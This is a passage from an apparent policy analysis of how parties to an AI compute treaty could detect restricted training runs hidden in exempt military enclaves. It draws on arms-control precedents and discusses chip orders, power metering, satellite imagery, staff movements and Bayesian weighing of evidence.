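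A state can also use a military exemption as an excuse before anyone has formally invoked it. Iran says it needs its enriched uranium, including material enriched to 60%, for nuclear-powered ships and submarines, and refuses to send any abroad. The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms at that level before the attacks of June 2025, and inspectors have had very little access since. Diario de Pernambuco's *Relatório da AIEA revela preocupação com as instalações nucleares do Irã* (2026) describes the dispute. Other governments may doubt Iran's explanation, but the rules allow the use of enriched uranium for naval propulsion. A state with an unusually large classified cluster could similarly say it needs the computers for intelligence analysis.

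### Small allowances and small closed areas

Some treaties allow a degree of secrecy but limit its scale. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state hold the most dangerous chemicals, such as nerve agents, for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals and protection against chemical attack. Part VI of its Verification Annex caps both the state's total holdings at any time and the amount it acquires in any year at one tonne. The state must declare its main production facility, which inspectors visit. The annex also limits each reaction vessel there to 100 litres, so the facility cannot quickly switch to mass production.

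One tonne could still kill a great many people, but is tiny compared with the roughly 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons that Russia declared. The limit works in principle because testing a gas mask takes far less nerve agent than fighting a war. Compute has no similar gap between permitted and restricted uses, because armed forces may want more chips for inference than a restricted training run would need. The limit on vessel size is perhaps a better model, because slow connections between groups of chips would similarly restrict what an enclave's equipment can do.

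It is hard to tell whether states have used this allowance to cover forbidden work. The best-known accusations of cheating, over sarin attacks in Syria and the 2018 nerve-agent poisoning in Salisbury, England, concerned undeclared chemicals, so they provide little evidence about whether declared facilities keep to the limit. They show why the parties to a compute agreement would have to keep looking for hidden sites after agreeing on a cap.

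The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty limits how much area a state can close to inspectors. If another state suspected a test, inspectors could search up to 1,000 square kilometers. The host state could close parts of that area, each no larger than 4 square kilometers, up to a total of 50 square kilometers, or 5% of the largest search area. Elsewhere, it could cover sensitive equipment and restrict radiation measurements to those that would help identify a nuclear explosion. This approach, called managed access, lets inspectors find out whether a test took place while the host protects unrelated secrets.

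The same size limits would be useless for compute, because a large data center fits inside 4 square kilometers. Negotiators would have to define closed areas as particular rooms and limit the power or the number of chips in them. The restriction on measurements would work better for compute, since an instrument at an enclave could be set to report only whether a large training run had taken place. But the treaty is not in force, so no government has had to accept these rules in a real inspection of its secret sites.

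### Where the comparison with chips fails

AI chips can switch between permitted and forbidden work, whereas a tank is easy to recognise whichever service owns it, and naval reactor fuel has few other uses. Counting all equipment, whichever service held it, would have solved most of the CFE dispute. Counting all chips in the same way would show whether a state was under its cap, but not whether it was using them for forbidden work.

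The chips also show no visible trace of a restricted training run. If a navy diverted some of its uranium, inspectors who later checked the fuel might find that some was missing. But after a restricted run, every chip in the enclave would still be there, in the same condition, and the state could return them all to a monitored data center with matching serial numbers.

Remedies that worked for weapons would often come too late for AI, because a training run produces a model that the state can copy. In 1991 the Soviet Union could make up for its extra naval weapons by removing 3,738 others. A state that had trained a forbidden model could delete it in front of witnesses, but the witnesses could not be sure that no copy remained. Daley makes the related point that detecting a run only after the model has been trained and copied provides information but no warning.

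He also points out that some nuclear agreements rested on parity and mutual vulnerability, which an AI race might lack. If it does, governments might use an exemption more readily than the older cases suggest.

These cases show that a major power has moved restricted equipment into a supposedly exempt service while a treaty was being concluded, and that other governments could reverse much of the effect when they had a detailed declaration and could withhold something the state wanted. The cases cannot be used to estimate how likely a state is to misuse an exemption. They were chosen because they involve exemptions or limits on secrecy, and historians are less likely to write about an exemption that caused no trouble. They also differ in kind, since the Soviet Union claimed an exemption that the CFE treaty did not contain, underground testing was openly permitted, and no state has yet used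 the naval fuel provision.

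## Signs that training has moved into an enclave

If an agreement exempts classified computers, the other parties can't examine what the chips are doing, but they can watch what enters and leaves an enclave. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues compared ten ways of detecting violations. Five need little or no help from the suspected state: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. The other five depend on inspections or on special features in the chips, which an exemption would mostly rule out. Wasil and colleagues warn that methods that don't require access have limited power to identify software violations, and a restricted training run in a lawful enclave is one such violation.

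Outside evidence is better at showing that an enclave has grown than at showing that a model is being trained there. An enclave may grow only because more staff want to use existing models, and a restricted training run may start on chips the enclave has held for years.

### Signs of growth

Orders and deliveries of chips are among the earliest signs. A declared inventory would list the chips. Without one, analysts could compare a country's chip imports with the needs of its known data centers, or governments could ask banks to report unusually large purchases of AI hardware. Wasil and colleagues cite a precedent from the early 2010s, when one bank's report of a suspicious transaction led investigators to an international bribery scheme and authorities seized more than $100 million.

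Sales records identify the owners of most frontier AI chips but could easily miss one enclave. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million such chips to the companies that own them. An order of 40,000 chips would be less than 1% of the remaining 4.5 million.

A large order may also be for routine replacements. An enclave that replaced its 40,000 chips every five years would order 8,000 a year without growing. Orders for network equipment may be more revealing, because training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does. Baker and colleagues suggest using suppliers' records to look for hidden data centers, which need many specialised parts besides chips. The same records could show what kind of cluster an enclave is building.

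More chips need more electricity, and *How to Catch a GPU* uses a ratio of roughly 1,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt. At that ratio, an enclave that added 30 megawatts could run about 30,000 more. Baker and colleagues note that large AI data centers often have their own substations or stand next to power plants, which satellites can usually see. New generators are weaker evidence, because a military base may want backup power regardless of what its computers are used for.

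Finding an unknown data center in a country's electricity records is difficult, partly because cryptocurrency mines and some factories have similarly steady loads. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, but that estimate probably misses many. An enclave at a known address is easier to watch because analysts can compare its power lines and cooling plant with what stood there a year earlier.

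Cooling equipment is the main feature that distinguishes a data center in satellite images. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents might fit into 2,000 square meters but would need large chillers or cooling towers. Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so one on a building that small stands out. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that a classifier built by Joshua Clymer recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one. The paper's estimate of what satellites can find rests on this one analysis, as it acknowledges.

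Epoch AI tracks data centers by combining satellite images with building permits and company documents. It found sites holding about 15% of the world's frontier AI chips this way, but it looked only for large sites, so the other 85% are not necessarily hard to find. An intelligence agency would probably publish few permits or documents, so analysts would have to rely more on satellite images.

Those images may be most useful during construction. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, found that underwater data centers would be easier to detect during construction and maintenance than during operation. On land, infrared images may also show that a finished site is giving off heat, but not what its chips are doing. *How to Catch a GPU* describes a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents as difficult to conceal, though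 it could not rule out large hidden sites.

New high-capacity cables between enclaves are another sign, because they could let several sites train one model. At 400 gigabits a second, sending the trillion-weight update would take 20 seconds, compared with 28 hours over the restricted connection described earlier. But armed forces also move satellite images and backup copies between sites, and these can fill a fast cable.

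### Signs that the chips are training a model

A large training project needs many skilled people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and these lists probably omit many construction and maintenance staff. Outsiders might notice if researchers stopped publishing, left their companies without announcing a new job, or applied for advertised jobs that require a security clearance. But 300 people would be only 6% of the 5,000 technical staff that the MIRI researcher attributed to the leading companies, and their departure could look like ordinary turnover.

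The best-known example of inferring secret research from scientists' silence concerns the atomic bomb. In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov looked in Western journals for responses to his work on nuclear fission and saw that the leading researchers had stopped publishing on the subject. He correctly concluded, more than three years before the first nuclear test, that their work had become secret, and he wrote to Stalin that April to urge a Soviet bomb project.

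The silence could also have been due to radar work, which had drawn many Western physicists away from their usual research. Moscow also had evidence from Soviet spies, who had reported on British bomb research in 1941. Flyorov's inference was still reasonable because fission researchers had published freely until shortly before, and he knew which names to look for. AI companies already keep much of their frontier research secret, so their silence is weaker evidence today. An analyst would do better to record how often particular researchers normally publish or change jobs, and look for departures from that pattern.

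A declared civilian run that stops without explanation is a more specific sign, and inspectors would know roughly how far the training had got. The state might have decided to finish the work in an enclave, but developers also abandon runs because the results disappoint or the money runs out. To prepare, the parties could record how many declared runs normally stop early and ask the developer of each stopped run what happened to the partly trained model.

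The last sign is a military system that does something no declared model should be able to do. For example, a ministry's cyber unit might begin to find software flaws much faster than the best permitted model can. But the unit may instead have written better software around an existing model or given it more computing time. The comparison also becomes harder as permitted models improve.

| Sign | What it shows | Innocent explanation | Before or after the model is finished |
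|---|---|---|---|
| Chip deliveries and server orders | The enclave can do more computation | Replacement of old chips, or wider use of existing models | Before, perhaps by months |
| Grid connections, generators and cooling | The enclave expects to use more power | Backup supply, or ordinary servers | Before |
| Construction and heat seen by satellite | The site is growing, or its chips are busy | Another military project, or inference | Before |
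| New high-capacity links | Sites can exchange a lot of data | Satellite images and backups | Before |
| Researchers leaving public work or gaining clearances | A secret project may have hired them | Ordinary job changes, or other classified work | Usually before |
| Declared civilian runs that stop | The work may have moved | Poor results or lack of money | Before |
| Unexpected capability in military systems | The state may have a better model | Better software, or more computing time | After |

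The earliest signs mostly concern computing capacity. Unexpected capability is the most direct evidence of a new model, but by the time it appears, the state may already have copied the model. Staff movements and stopped runs are the only signs in the table that are both fairly early and related to training, and neither is strong evidence by itself. A state that reused existing chips might produce no sign of growth in capacity.

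### Training and inference on an electricity meter

Power use might help fill this gap, because training and inference use electricity differently. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training as running thousands of chips at or near their rated power for several days to several months. The load from inference varies with users' requests. A large load that stayed almost flat for weeks would therefore suggest training, though an agency processing a backlog of images day and night might produce much the same pattern.

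Peak power draw offers another clue. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites measurements in which training peaked at about 97% of rated power and inference at about 79%. For 40,000 H100s, with a combined rating of 28 megawatts, that would mean peaks of about 27 megawatts in training and 22 in inference. But about 32,600 H100s would also peak at 22 megawatts while training. An observer who doesn't know how many chips are inside can't tell these two cases apart, so a reliable inventory would make power readings more useful.

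Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to classify a chip's work from its power consumption if a state were trying to mislead the verifier, but that it might be feasible if the verifier had temporary access to the code and could collect correctly labelled examples. Baker and colleagues treat the method as a supplement to stronger checks because it is too coarse to distinguish permitted training from forbidden training.

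More frequent power measurements reveal more. When many chips train one model, they compute together and then pause to exchange results, typically about once a second. Power falls by around 30% during each pause. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for finding this rhythm in a whole facility's electricity use, even when the rhythm speeds up or slows down. The method divides the readings into short segments, measures which frequencies stand out in each, and looks for one that persists from one segment to the next while shifting only gradually.

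In simulations with no attempt at evasion, the method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a facility running only inference would trigger about three false alarms daily. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the results over time. The most effective evasion they tested hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute periods, but the combined test caught 87% of those runs within a day, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run.

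In a small experiment, that evasion also increased the compute needed to reach the same result by 93%. If the increase were similar for large models, a year of training on 40,000 H100s would use 5 × 10^26 FLOP but achieve only as much as about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP of ordinary training. Metering could therefore strengthen a capacity cap even when it failed to detect a run. But the experiment used a model with only 30 million weights, and a more skilful operator might find a way to evade the test with less extra compute.

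A positive result would not prove a violation. Some inference jobs, such as the bulk testing of a finished model, also have a regular rhythm, and so may computations unrelated to AI, such as a weapons laboratory's simulations. The method also detects fine-tuning and small training runs, which an agreement might allow. The readings alone could not reliably show whether a run had crossed the legal limit.

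The method might work from the edge of a site, but only if the host let the verifier keep its own tamper-evident meter on the facility's supply line. The meter would have to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Ordinary utility records, with one reading every fifteen minutes, are 1,800 times too slow. If the line also fed barracks and workshops, their loads would add noise, though in the simulations the method still worked when the main run accounted for only a fifth of the AI load. Kimpson and colleagues have not yet tested the method on a real multi-chip facility.

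A rival without permission to install a meter would have to look for traces farther away on the grid. AI workloads can change a data center's power use by megawatts within a second, according to *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026), and *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) examines how such changes can disturb the wider grid. For 40,000 H100s, a 30% swing would be about 8 megawatts. A nearby sensor might detect that swing, but governments rarely control sensors on a rival's power lines, and 8 megawatts is small compared with the load on a national grid. No published test appears to show that anyone can tell training from inference at an enclave without the host's help.

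Measurements closer to the chips have produced better evidence. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded it running 17 AI models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. It detected training only 48% to 88% of the time against the hardest of four evasion strategies, but an additional rule raised this to at least 98%. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a related test that compares such measurements with the operator's declaration and with earlier recordings of permitted work. Both tests need a sensor at the chip, so an exemption would exclude them along with other checks inside enclaves.

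### How much several signs prove

An analyst can combine signs by estimating each one's likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely the sign would be if training had moved into an enclave than if it had not. Multiplying the original odds that training has moved by the ratio gives the new odds.

Suppose an analyst starts with a 5% probability that training has moved into an enclave, or odds of 1 to 19. A sign that is twice as likely if training has moved as if it hasn't raises the odds to 2 to 19, or about 10%. Three independent signs that are 5, 3 and 2 times as likely if training has moved would instead multiply the original odds by 30, giving 30 to 19, or about 61%.

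In practice, the signs are rarely independent. Suppose the ratio of 5 comes from chip deliveries, the ratio of 3 from a new grid connection and the ratio of 2 from new cooling towers. Anyone who installs that many chips needs power and cooling, whatever the chips are for. Once the analyst knows about the chips, the other two signs add almost nothing, and the suspicion should be about 21% instead of 61%. In the earlier example about sabotage, attacking a military site made sense only above 60%, so an analyst who counted one expansion as three separate signs could wrongly conclude that an attack was justified.

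Signs from different sources can have a common cause other than a restricted run. For example, a government that fears a war may buy chips, recruit researchers and improve its military software in the same year. Analysts who have noticed one sign also look harder for others, and some of what they find would have been there even without a restricted run.

The absence of an expected sign is also evidence. Suppose well-known researchers would leave public work in 60% of cases where training had moved, and in 20% where it had not. If nobody has left, the analyst should halve the odds, and even the independent calculation falls from 61% to about 44%. Checking many sites also makes a false alarm more likely. If each of 20 enclaves with no frontier training has a 5% chance of looking suspicious in a given year, there is a 64% chance that at least one will.

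The ratios are also guesses, because nobody has a record of known cases to calculate them from. With ratios of 3, 2 and 1.5, three independent signs would raise the suspicion to only about 32%. Analysts should therefore write down their estimates before a dispute begins, when they have less reason to choose numbers that support a conclusion.

### Responding to suspicion

Baker and colleagues suggest beginning with a request for clarification, preferably through a permanent commission of experts from each side. Specific questions work best. If a party asks why an enclave needs another 30 megawatts, the host can name a purpose, and others can later compare that purpose with the enclave's deliveries and construction. The asking party may have to reveal something about its evidence, which is a problem if the evidence came from a spy. The request also needs a deadline, because 40,000 H100s could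 perform about 4 × 10^25 FLOP during a month of talks.

If the answer is unconvincing, the parties could study the suspected site more closely by taking more satellite images, checking suppliers' records and interviewing people who have worked there. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to be effective, while Baker and colleagues are less sure. Wasil and colleagues recommend regular meetings with employees, since a government might otherwise stop a potential whistleblower from contacting the verifier. They also cite the $83 million in awards shared by three people in the United States who reported misconduct at the bank Merrill Lynch. Money may be less persuasive to cleared staff who risk prison for reporting.

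The next step could be managed access at the perimeter, with inspectors examining the cooling plant and outgoing cables while the host covers unrelated equipment. They might then install a power meter on the supply line for several days. The host's specialists could inspect the meter first, and it could report only whether it had detected the pattern of power use typical of training. This would reveal much less than a visit to the chips, but the method must first work on real data centers.

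A positive reading would justify more questions but not an immediate finding of guilt, since the enclave might be running a permitted job. Baker and colleagues also suggest that, in extreme cases, a verifier could demand that a state switch off some of its AI clusters during an investigation. Few armed forces would switch off computers they need for intelligence or missile warning, so the demand would have to be limited to particular groups of chips. Partial penalties could also help by deterring a state from committing a large violation through a series of small, ambiguous ones.

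Refusing to let inspectors into an exempt enclave is weak evidence of hidden training, as the earlier examples showed, but refusing a meter at the fence could be stronger evidence. Suppose the signs have raised suspicion to 21%, a guilty ministry would certainly refuse the meter, and only 30% of innocent ministries would. A refusal then raises suspicion to about 47%. That might justify sanctions or suspending chip deliveries, but it is still below the 60% needed for an attack in the earlier example. Negotiators could make refusals more informative by requiring states to accept a few narrow checks at the perimeter, even if the enclaves remain exempt.
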